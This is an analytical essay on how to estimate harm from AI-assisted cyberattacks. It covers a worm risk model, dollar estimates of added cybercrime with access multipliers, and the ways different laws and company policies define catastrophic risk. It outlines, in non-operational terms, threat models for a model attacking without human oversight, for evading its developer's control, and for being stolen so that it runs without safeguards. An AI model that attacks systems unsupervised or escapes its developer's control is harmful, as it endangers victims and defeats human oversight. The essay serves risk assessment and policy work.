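In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), researchers at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, work through the calculation for one kind of attack. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. They consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines.

They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is developing what they call an "elite exploit". An exploit qualifies if it works over a network without the victim doing anything, lets the attacker run any code, gives at least an administrator's control, and is effective on more than 10 million systems. If AI made these exploits easy to develop, many more people could release a destructive worm.

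History suggests that some of those people would. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, one of which, ILOVEYOU, reached about 50 million computers. Email filters and regular software updates later made this much harder. In the records Halstead and Righetti use, which run to 2023, the only major worms after 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, both released by states.

Analysts at the US National Security Agency spent nearly a year finding a flaw in Windows and writing an exploit for it, called EternalBlue. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit and published it in April 2017. North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm in May, and Russia used it in the NotPetya worm in June. The timing suggests that even states with large hacking teams were short of exploits this good, or wanted to keep their own for spying rather than use them up on a worm.

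Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one, and Halstead and Righetti point out that the price would collapse if ordinary hackers could make these exploits.

But the leak is also evidence that an elite exploit isn't enough to cause damage on WannaCry's scale. Once EternalBlue was public, anyone could try to build a worm around it, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang released one as destructive as WannaCry before most machines were patched. Even WannaCry, which North Korea built, was full of errors. A model that wrote excellent exploits but gave no help with the rest of the worm might therefore add much less risk. Halstead and Righetti think a model that good at exploits would probably help with the rest too, since both depend on general programming ability.

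Attackers may also be able to cause similar damage without an elite exploit. Expert reviewers said, for example, that a worm could combine several weaker exploits. If so, a threshold based on elite exploits would trigger too late.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems. A security researcher found a kill switch in it, and after seven hours it stopped encrypting new machines. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion, though their estimates go up to $4 billion.

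NotPetya began in accounting software that most Ukrainian firms used, and infected roughly 670,000 systems. It was meant to hurt Ukraine, but it also reached foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk, and damaged firms in Russia. Halstead and Righetti estimate the total cost at about $10 billion.

The NotPetya figure comes mainly from one academic study, which found $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among companies that depended on them. The total may be too high, because rivals may have gained some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. Halstead and Righetti also calculated a worldwide loss from a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the national loss, and got $2.6 billion. They trust that figure less, but the gap between the two estimates shows how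 uncertain the damage from even a well-known attack is.

Halstead and Righetti also estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion in damage. WannaCry's kill switch was an accident, and NotPetya's makers had limited how it spread, so modest changes to the code could have made either worm much worse. They add that the danger may be lower today because security has improved.

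### From exploits to dollars

A worm needs an attacker who is both able and willing to release it. Halstead and Righetti divide possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, the table gives median estimates of two probabilities: that at least one member would be willing to release a destructive worm in a given year, and that a member could develop an elite exploit in a year without further progress in AI. Each cell lists the estimates of the two authors, the surveyed cybersecurity experts and the surveyed "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

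| Attacker | Estimated number | Willing (authors / experts / forecasters) | Able to develop an elite exploit (same order) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist | About 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Individual professional | 10,000–100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
| Team of ten, such as a criminal gang | 100–1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| State team of 100, such as North Korea's | 10–50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
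| Leading state, such as the US or China | About 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

The states that can make a computer worm today are mostly unwilling to release one. A model that gives individuals a state's abilities would be dangerous even if it did nothing for states, because it could equip the people most willing to release a worm, who currently can't make one.

For each class *i*, Halstead and Righetti multiply ability by willingness to get *pᵢ*, the chance of an attack from that class within a year. Ability here covers both the exploit and the rest of the worm. They then calculate:

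expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The formula covers only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might lead people to improve their security or inspire imitators.

Using the median estimates, the chance of an attack without further AI progress is about 4% a year. If each attack costs $10 billion, as NotPetya did, the expected loss is about $420 million a year. If AI raised the individual professionals' chance of developing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, the chance of an attack would rise to only 6%, and the expected loss by about $160 million, because these professionals have an estimated 8% chance of completing the rest of the worm. If AI also made the rest of the work easy, the chance of an attack would rise to about 25%, and the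 expected loss by about $2 billion. An evaluator who tests only exploit writing would miss this difference.

The formula may understate the danger from large classes of attackers because it treats all members of a class as equally capable, so that they all succeed or all fail. If instead ten professionals were willing to attack and each had an independent 25% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 94%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate factor.

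The widest disagreement is about criminal gangs. The paper gives a 4% chance that any gang would be willing, while the median forecaster gives 90%. If AI made every gang capable, the expected loss from gangs would be $400 million a year using the paper's estimate and $9 billion using the median forecaster's.

The low figure has some support. Worms attract police attention, and the gang behind Conficker, which infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had become too conspicuous. Worms also make little money. WannaCry collected about $250,000 in ransom, while North Korea stole $81 million in a single targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank. But terrorist groups are in the same class as criminal gangs, and terrorists may care less about money or arrest.

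### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts responded. In a second wave, in December and January, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts responded. The expert medians in the table come from those 4. The experts were recruited partly because they were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

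Respondents compared a world without further AI progress to one where a study had found that frontier AI let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits after three months of full-time work. They were told to assume the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

In the risk model, this advance adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly rather than factor by factor. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

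The last figure looks high compared with the historical record. If damage rose at most fivefold to at least $10 billion, respondents must have expected at least $2 billion a year without the AI advance. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or some $700 million a year spread over 2009 to 2023. Respondents may reasonably have been allowing for a $100 billion worm, but their estimate would then depend heavily on an event nobody has observed.

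Halstead and Righetti describe their numbers as guides to the order of magnitude. Read that way, the survey supports their main recommendation that developers should test for this ability and consider safeguards if a model has it. The survey is too imprecise to show whether the added harm is $2 billion or $8 billion.

### What Mythos Preview changed

At the time of the survey, models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. The survey described a level of capability that the median expert expected AI to reach in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that Mythos then improved dramatically on earlier models at developing exploits, and that both forecasts now look conservative.

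They don't think the level has been reached, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model with the same ability and no safeguards would reach it. They did not study Mythos's exploits in depth.

Few of the best-known test results since then involve elite exploits. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, and Astra's browser attack required the victim to open a file. Mythos Preview's attack on the FreeBSD file-sharing server came closer to an elite exploit because it worked from another machine.

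The survey's scenario also concerns what people can do with a model's help, but developers mostly test models working alone. To find out whether a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months, someone would have to recruit such hackers and run a trial.

### A $500 billion baseline

Worms are rare, and most cybercrime is ordinary fraud and extortion. Anterola and colleagues, who proposed the trigger based on The Last Ones, also estimated how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to total cybercrime.

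The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from an earlier paper by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, two of whom also wrote the GovAI worm report. It includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report a crime.

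Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts there would be if anyone could use the model through the developer's servers, and what share of those attempts would succeed. The table shows five of the ten.

| Kind of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
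| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 80 million | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | 500,000 | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations | 2,500 | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
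| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |

The total for all ten is $67.9 billion a year. The wholesaler belongs in the second row, where AI leads to 15,000 more successful attacks (50,000 × 30%).

Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations make up less than a thousandth of the total, although results of that kind made Mythos Preview famous. Anterola and colleagues assume that the model mostly draws less skilled people into these attacks, and that nearly all of their attempts fail. They also count each victim separately, so the table leaves out worms that use one exploit to damage hundreds of thousands of machines. This helps explain why Halstead and Righetti find billions of dollars of added harm from an ability that adds very little to the total here.

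### A multiplier for access

The $67.9 billion estimate applies only if the model is open to the public. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a number representing how much of the danger remains, with public access through the developer's servers set at 1.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, as an open-weight model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
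| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted access depends on the attacker. It is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who will rarely pass the checks, and 0.09 for leading states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers.

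Anterola and colleagues then work out how far a developer would have to reduce access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

The safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the danger of public access. Anyone who accepts the 1.5% target is also assuming that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.015).

By this estimate, vetted access meets the target, since it leaves about 0.5% of the danger. But if vetting left a little over three times as much danger as assumed, the harm would exceed $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues guessed the multipliers. Measuring them would require data on how often impostors pass the checks, how often users get round the safeguards and how easily someone could steal the model. The researchers therefore present 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, and they don't claim that any existing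 safeguards meet it.

### Testing the $67.9 billion

The extra attempts and most of the success rates are also guesses. The main exception is the 60% success rate against large firms, which comes directly from Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones. That rate accounts for $18 billion of the total, including data theft from large firms. The other $49.9 billion would remain even if the model had failed all 10 attempts.

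So most of the estimate doesn't depend on the test result. Across that result's wide confidence interval, 26% to 88%, the total only varies from about $58 billion to $76 billion. When Anterola and colleagues estimated the same success rate by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, they got 8.4%, about a seventh of the figure they used. They say they have not resolved the difference.

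Other choices make the estimate too low. The calculation counts only extra attempts, so it leaves out any help the model gives existing attackers. Ransomware gangs already make 500,000 attempts a year on small and medium-sized firms, and 20% of them succeed. If the model raised that success rate to the 30% assumed for new attempts, it would add $27.5 billion a year. Doing the same for all attacks where the assumed success rate with AI is higher than the current one would add $96.5 billion and more than double the total. Not every attacker would use the model, but many of those who gain most from it would probably be criminals already.

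The division of the $500 billion is also questionable. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to that total. By those figures, a national-scale attack costing $10 billion already succeeds about 1.2 times a year without AI, but Halstead and Righetti consider NotPetya, which cost about that much, one of the most damaging cyberattacks ever.

Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion figure from California's SB-53, where it refers to property damage from a single incident, but they compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and say they use the SB-53 figure only to indicate a rough scale.

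In the full table, only two kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success, and AI adds about one success every 380 years across the two combined. The same figures therefore put public access almost 68 times over the limit if the limit applies to yearly harm, but almost never over it if it applies to single incidents.

A limit of $1 billion a year would also be very strict. It is 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, so almost any tool that helped criminals a little would exceed it. Anterola and colleagues are most confident that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, and the estimate supports this conclusion because even the lowest baseline in their range gives $13.6 billion. But a developer would still need to explain why $1 billion a year is the right limit for its decision.

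### When the factors are connected

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when the factors depend on each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals obtain a restricted model. If they do, they make 20,000 attempts and succeed 20% of the time. If they don't, they make 10,000 and succeed 10% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2,500, the average of 4,000 and 1,000. But multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 2,250 (15,000 × 15%).

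Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to account for connections between risk factors. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by probabilities, such as the chance that attacks increase if criminals obtain the model. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others that depend on it. For example, a reported theft of the model would raise both the expected number of attempted attacks and their success rate.

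The method can combine test scores with other evidence, such as incident reports, and show how uncertain the result is. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold. A network would make the guesses in the $67.9 billion estimate easier to see and update, but someone would still have to supply the probabilities.

### Gains for defenders

The main objection to both dollar estimates is that they leave out the help defenders would get from the same model. Because of that help, AI could lead to more attacks and still reduce total harm. In the invented example at the start of this section, twice as many attempts would cause no extra damage if firms used AI to halve the attackers' success rate.

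Halstead and Righetti say that their formula assumes no benefit to defence. They discuss AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence separately, and conclude that it is uncertain and likely to change over time. Respondents who estimated the overall risk directly could make their own allowance for defence, but the published medians don't show how much they allowed.

Anterola and colleagues test how much their assumption matters. About 73% of their total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common attacks, where they believe defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders cancelled half of that added harm, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, the total would fall to about $18 billion.

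But this test counts only the harm that AI adds. Defenders could also use AI to prevent some of the existing $500 billion in harm, and a 14% reduction would cancel out the whole $67.9 billion. Neither calculation includes this possible benefit, so they can't show whether releasing a model would do more harm than good.

The history of worms suggests that defenders do well in the long run but attackers have the advantage in the short run. In 2004, Microsoft changed how Windows XP handled updates. The share of users with up-to-date systems then rose from 5% to 90%, and major worms by individual hackers soon disappeared from the records. But when Microsoft published a fix for the EternalBlue flaw in March 2017, two months before WannaCry and three before NotPetya, many organisations still hadn't installed it by the time the worms arrived. A developer deciding when to release a model therefore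 needs a separate estimate of expected harm for the first few months after release.

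## Telling a serious cyber risk from a world-ending one

An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from 5,000 extortions of firms like the wholesaler, at $200,000 each, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. These dangers call for different precautions, so a developer also has to judge how bad a single outcome could get. The usual terms are little help because their meanings vary. "Catastrophic" has a much milder meaning in California law than in Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI uses "severe harm" for very different amounts of damage in two of its documents.

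### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. It must be a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The definition also depends on what the model does. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and one that evades the control of its developer or user. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

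Under the law's definition, expert help with a biological weapon therefore counts, but help with a cyberattack does not. If a gang gets an exploit from a model and then runs the attack itself, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. This may be an oversight, because the legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a possible source of catastrophic risk.

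The law also does not specify whose oversight counts. If the attacker's does, the definition covers an attack in which a criminal gives the model a goal and leaves it to run unsupervised, but not one in which the criminal directs the model at every step.

The $1 billion threshold is also hard to apply. It covers damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. But most of the estimated cost of the NotPetya worm was revenue lost by companies that depended on the victims, and a court might not treat a lost sale as lost property. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the bill referred to "rights in money or property", which looks broader, and required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The drafters later chose 50, and the text gives no estimate of what society can withstand to support that figure. From 2027, a state department must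 recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different threshold, "critical harm", which Mondaq summarises as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced this with California's term and definition. The bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

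Both laws require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but neither bans a model that poses one. If the harm occurs, developers must report the incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws exclude lawful activity of the US federal government, so a lawful American military operation using a model would not count as a catastrophic risk, even if it caused far more than $1 billion in damage.

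The European Union's code of practice sets no figure for deaths or financial loss in its cyber category. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes "cyber offence" as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Because it includes enabling attacks, this definition covers the gang that California's leaves out. Under the code, it matters whether a harm spreads quickly, sets off other harms or is hard to reverse, but each developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk. This avoids an arbitrary line at 50 deaths, although it lets two companies reach opposite conclusions about the same danger.

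### What the companies mean

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it deliberately set the bar high and that its safety measures also address many smaller harms. Under this definition, the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident or an unsupervised model, and "economic damage" clearly includes lost revenue.

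OpenAI's other policy, written to comply with the laws, has a much lower bar. Its definition of "severe harm" includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The Preparedness Framework's "hundreds of billions" is at least 200 times that financial figure, if it means $200 billion or more. OpenAI acknowledges that the framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so the meaning of "severe harm" in an OpenAI document depends on which policy it refers to. The higher figure may change in the rewrite of the framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

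Most harm from cyberattacks is financial, so it matters how each definition weighs money against deaths. California's figures treat 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million per person. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the ratio is $100 million per person. Neither California nor OpenAI was trying to put a price on a life, but OpenAI's threshold for financial harm is higher, relative to its threshold for deaths, than California's.

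Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets an even higher threshold, defining catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses the figures in SB 53 in separate documents. For new chemical and biological weapons, it sets a more concrete threshold of an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

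Put in order of size, the definitions make a rough scale.

| Level | Size of the harm | Where the definition comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | California and New York, which call it "catastrophic" |
| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
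| Global catastrophe | As bad as COVID-19 or worse, or global systems fundamentally destabilised | Anthropic, which calls it "catastrophic" |
| Existential | Human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers | The usual meaning of existential risk |

The levels are very unevenly spaced. Two thousand deaths are 40 times as many as 50, but COVID-19 killed millions, and extinction would mean about 8 billion deaths. Existential harm also differs in kind, because it would leave no survivors, or none able to rebuild. COVID-19 did not come close to that, so a weapon could meet Anthropic's yardstick without threatening humanity's survival.

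### Three incidents under the definitions

Suppose a worm built with a model's help does $10 billion of damage, about as much as NotPetya, and kills nobody. A second worm does $100 billion of damage, roughly the worst-case estimate for NotPetya and WannaCry, and also kills nobody. In a third, invented incident, attackers shut down the computers of a large hospital group for three weeks. The outage costs $300 million and causes 60 patient deaths.

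| Definition | $10 billion worm | $100 billion worm | Hospital outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York, if people run the attack with the model's help | No | No | No |
| California and New York, if the model attacks unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU code, cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI, legal compliance policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Just short | No |
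| Anthropic, catastrophic risk | No | Probably not | No |
| Existential risk | No | No | No |

The answers for the worms in the second row assume that at least $1 billion of the damage is to property. The answers for Europe assume that the worms reach it. The European answer for the hospital outage is unclear because one hospital group may not be "large-scale" and the attackers may have used a simple method.

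Under the California and New York laws, whether a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk depends on who ran it. The $100 billion worm wouldn't count if a gang released it, even though a far less costly outage caused by the model acting alone would. A developer that looked only for catastrophic risk as these laws define it could therefore leave out the most familiar danger, criminals using its model as a tool.

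Under OpenAI's main policy, even the $100 billion worm would not count as severe harm. The model that helped build it might still be rated Critical, because that level depends on the model's ability. Ordinary crime could also reach the threshold for severe harm, because OpenAI's definition has no time limit. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. At that rate, the total would pass $200 billion in three years.

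The hospital deaths would be the hardest part to establish, because some of the patients were already very ill and doctors would have to estimate how many would have survived with working computers. An estimate of 60 deaths might have a range of 35 to 85, so the true number could be above or below California's threshold of 50. But serious injuries also count towards that threshold, so an outage this deadly would probably exceed it anyway.

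The table also describes the incidents as if they had already happened. But a developer has to decide before release whether such an incident is a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the laws don't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material.

### Why cyberattacks usually rank below pandemics

The victims of most cyberattacks lose money and time but usually recover, whereas deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed. A company with good backups can restore its files, and one without them can often rebuild its records from those of its customers and banks. Maersk, one of NotPetya's best-known victims, still runs one of the world's largest shipping fleets.

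Defences also spread faster against a worm than against a disease. Once a program's maintainers have written a fix, they can send it to every machine at almost no cost, though many owners install it late. A vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, and then someone has to make and give every dose.

A worm is also limited by the software it can attack. An exploit for one operating system usually does nothing to another, whereas almost everyone may be susceptible to a new biological virus. Even if every computer failed, people would die only indirectly, because hospitals, water supplies and other things they depend on need computers. In 1950 the world had about 2.5 billion people and almost no computers. Suddenly losing all computers would put today's 8 billion people in far more danger than people faced then, because food and medicine now arrive through systems that computers run. But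 humanity would go extinct only if nobody anywhere managed to live as people did in 1950.

OpenAI's descriptions of its Critical level reflect this difference. It warns of "millions of deaths" and "few available societal safeguards" for biology, but of a "catastrophe" with no stated death toll for cybersecurity. Anthropic's table of thresholds has two rows for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyber.

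Comparing cyberattacks with epidemics can be unfair, because people tend to set an ordinary cyberattack beside the worst imaginable epidemic, when most outbreaks of disease are small too. The risk of extinction depends on how bad the worst cases could be, and history is a poor guide to those. The states behind the 2017 worms needed stolen or scarce exploits, and one worm had a kill switch, so those attacks don't show what an attacker could do with hundreds of exploits at once.

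OpenAI's argument for taking the worst case seriously depends on exploits for all software, which the company says "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors" who could attack military or industrial systems or OpenAI itself. The variety of the world's software would then no longer protect it, and maintainers could not write fixes fast enough. But the Critical threshold requires exploits only for "many" hardened systems, which is much less than all software. Astra met it with exploits for a browser, an operating system and a range of less protected programs. A model can therefore meet the threshold without being able to cause the catastrophe OpenAI describes alongside it.

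### "No AI product does"

James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, takes the opposite view: "Mythos does not create existential risk. No AI product does." He argues that leading powers such as Russia, China and the United States have probably had similar abilities for years, at greater cost. They hold back for fear that a major attack could escalate into war, and a better tool doesn't remove that fear. Advanced criminal groups already succeed so often that Mythos mostly saves them money. Lewis expects weaker states and less skilled criminals to gain the most, and he predicts a damaging surge in crime.

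Lewis wants governments to deter attackers with policing, punishment and retaliation short of force. He doesn't rely on the usual argument that defenders can patch the flaws, because he thinks there are already too many. His case therefore depends on deterrence, which is strongest against states and large gangs and weakest against terrorist groups and individuals who expect not to be caught. These last two belong to the class of attackers he expects to gain most from the model.

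Lewis gives good reasons to doubt that Mythos makes an all-out attack by a major power much more likely. But they don't establish that no AI product could create an existential risk, a claim about every model, including ones that help with biology. He also concedes that the full danger may not be visible at first, because states are likely to exploit new flaws to hide code in networks for later use.

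Anyone who thinks a cyberattack could end civilisation has to explain why society could not recover from the damage. The most plausible explanations involve essential services, nuclear weapons or disease.

### A long failure of power, water or payments

A blackout of a few hours is a nuisance to most people. To threaten a society, attackers would have to get into many separately run networks, reach the equipment as well as the office computers, and cause a failure that the operators couldn't undo by restarting machines or working them by hand. The failure would have to last for weeks, long enough for hospitals to run out of generator fuel, water to go untreated and food to stop reaching the shops.

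There is some evidence for the early steps. Models have completed an attack on a simulated industrial site and found zero-days in software used in a simulated power plant. Lewis writes that China has already broken into critical infrastructure. An attacker with hidden access to many utilities could shut them down simultaneously, which would be much harder to handle than a series of separate failures.

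A failure like this could reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm without killing anyone. If an economy that produces $25 trillion a year lost a tenth of its output for 30 days, the loss would be about $205 billion. Thousands of deaths would also be plausible if the power stayed off in winter.

It is much harder to see how the failure would become permanent. Attackers who damage large transformers or pumps do more lasting harm than attackers who delete files, because a utility can't restore burnt-out equipment from a backup. But engineers can still repair part of a grid, ration electricity and bring in equipment from elsewhere. For civilisation to collapse, the attack would have to disable most of the world's grids, including those of countries that could otherwise send help, and prevent repairs until people lost the skills and organisation needed to make them. Success against one simulated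 plant is very weak evidence that an attack could do any of this.

Payments are easier to disrupt from a distance and easier to replace. Lewis considers banks the most troubling of the new targets because they have defended themselves better than most, and newly found flaws could change that. But a payments failure leaves farms, factories and lorries intact. A government could guarantee debts and distribute cash or ration cards while the banks rebuilt their records. The main danger is that panic would spread faster than the government could act, as can happen in an ordinary banking crisis.

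### Nuclear warning and command

A cyberattack that led to nuclear war would do its damage through weapons that already exist. Backups and software fixes would not help once the missiles had been launched, so the usual reasons for ranking cyber harm below extinction don't apply here.

In the most direct version, an attacker makes a warning system report missiles that aren't there, or cuts leaders off from their own forces. The attacker would have to get into some of the most closely guarded systems in the world and make the false picture match every other source of warning. Leaders would then have to believe it and order a launch within minutes. The nuclear exchange would also have to be large enough to cause a collapse that the survivors never recovered from.

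A cyberattack could lead to nuclear war more directly, without anyone breaking into nuclear systems. If a country's power or communications failed during a crisis, it might conclude that its enemy was preparing to strike. A criminal group could cause this by accident if it attacked the networks involved at that moment. Lewis's argument about restraint is less reassuring here, because states that avoid escalation can still misread an attack that neither of them ordered. He acknowledges that tools like Mythos would allow faster and more extensive attacks once an armed conflict had begun.

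There is very little public evidence on whether a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems. OpenAI mentions this path but doesn't describe the steps. Success against browsers, office networks and simulated industrial sites doesn't show how a model would do against military systems, which may not be connected to the internet. Outside testers can't find out, because governments keep the details of those systems secret. OpenAI similarly says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

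The strongest protection is probably that a human decides whether to launch. A model's skill at finding flaws has little effect on whether a president trusts a single alarm. Governments can strengthen this protection without knowing anything about the model, for example by requiring independent confirmation of a warning and keeping a direct line open to rivals.

### Help to a biological attack

An attacker could also use hacking to get what a biological attack requires, such as unpublished research or an AI model with strong biological skills. Stealing the model is more worrying, because the thief could run it without safeguards. In the biological weapons section of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers show that neither the use of their products nor the theft of their models would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

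Astra succeeded against software components like those in OpenAI's systems. This is some evidence that a model could help with such a theft, though the real systems have further layers of protection.

Someone with a stolen model would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce an agent that spreads and release it. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to new chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Hacking lowers that barrier only if the stolen model can replace the experts. The danger of this route therefore depends mainly on how good models become at biology. A developer with thorough biological safeguards but weak security may have less protection than it thinks.

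Of the three routes, this one could most clearly lead to millions of deaths, because a disease can spread without further help from the attacker. It is also the route where hacking contributes least to the harm itself. A developer should treat the theft as a reason for better security and count the epidemic as a biological risk. Otherwise it may count the same deaths in both categories and conclude that hacking is as deadly as a pandemic.

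### Small chances of enormous harm

All three routes require several unlikely things to happen in turn. Suppose that a route has five steps and that each has a 10% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole sequence is then

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people works out to 80,000 expected deaths. That is more than a thousand times the death toll of the hospital outage, even if the outage is certain to happen. People who worry most about existential risk often reason that a tiny chance of a large enough harm can matter more than a likely disaster of ordinary size.

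All five figures are guesses. If each chance is 5% instead of 10%, the expected number of deaths falls to 2,500. If the first step has a 10% chance and each of the others has a 30% chance after it, the number rises to about 6.5 million. A nuclear crisis could raise the later chances in this way, because it makes both a false alarm more believable and a hasty response more likely. Few experts could say confidently which of these sets of figures is closest to the truth.

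A developer can't base a decision on an estimate that varies by a factor of 2,600 depending on which reasonable-looking guesses go into it, but it can still use the list of steps to work out where a precaution would help most. For theft, better security makes the earliest step, which the developer controls, less likely. For a long blackout, the most useful measures are spare equipment and practice in manual operation, which utilities and governments have to provide.

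### What restriction does and doesn't imply

The three incidents show that a model can need restricting even if it can't end the world, although some people argue otherwise. None of the incidents threatens humanity, but a developer would have good reason to prevent any of them if it could do so without giving up too much.

Suppose, with invented figures, that open access to a model creates a 20% chance of the $10 billion worm in the coming year and that vetting customers would reduce the chance to 5%. Vetting would prevent an expected loss of $1.5 billion (15% × $10 billion), so it would be worthwhile if it cost $500 million in lost sales and slower software repairs, but not if it cost $2 billion. Neither conclusion depends on the possibility of extinction.

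Lewis still takes dangers short of extinction seriously. He thinks the disruption from Mythos may become "intolerable, if not existential", and he wants a much stronger response to criminals and hostile states. He focuses on deterring attackers and doesn't discuss limits on who may use the model. Someone could accept his view of existential risk and still favour a temporary restriction to give maintainers time to fix the flaws the model has found.

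The opposite mistake is to assume that a model must be world-ending because its developer restricted it. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not support this assumption. In August OpenAI defined the Critical level without mentioning extinction, and in September it set out safeguards for releasing the model. A company that thought customers could use a model to end civilisation would have little reason to sell it for invoice work, even with filters.

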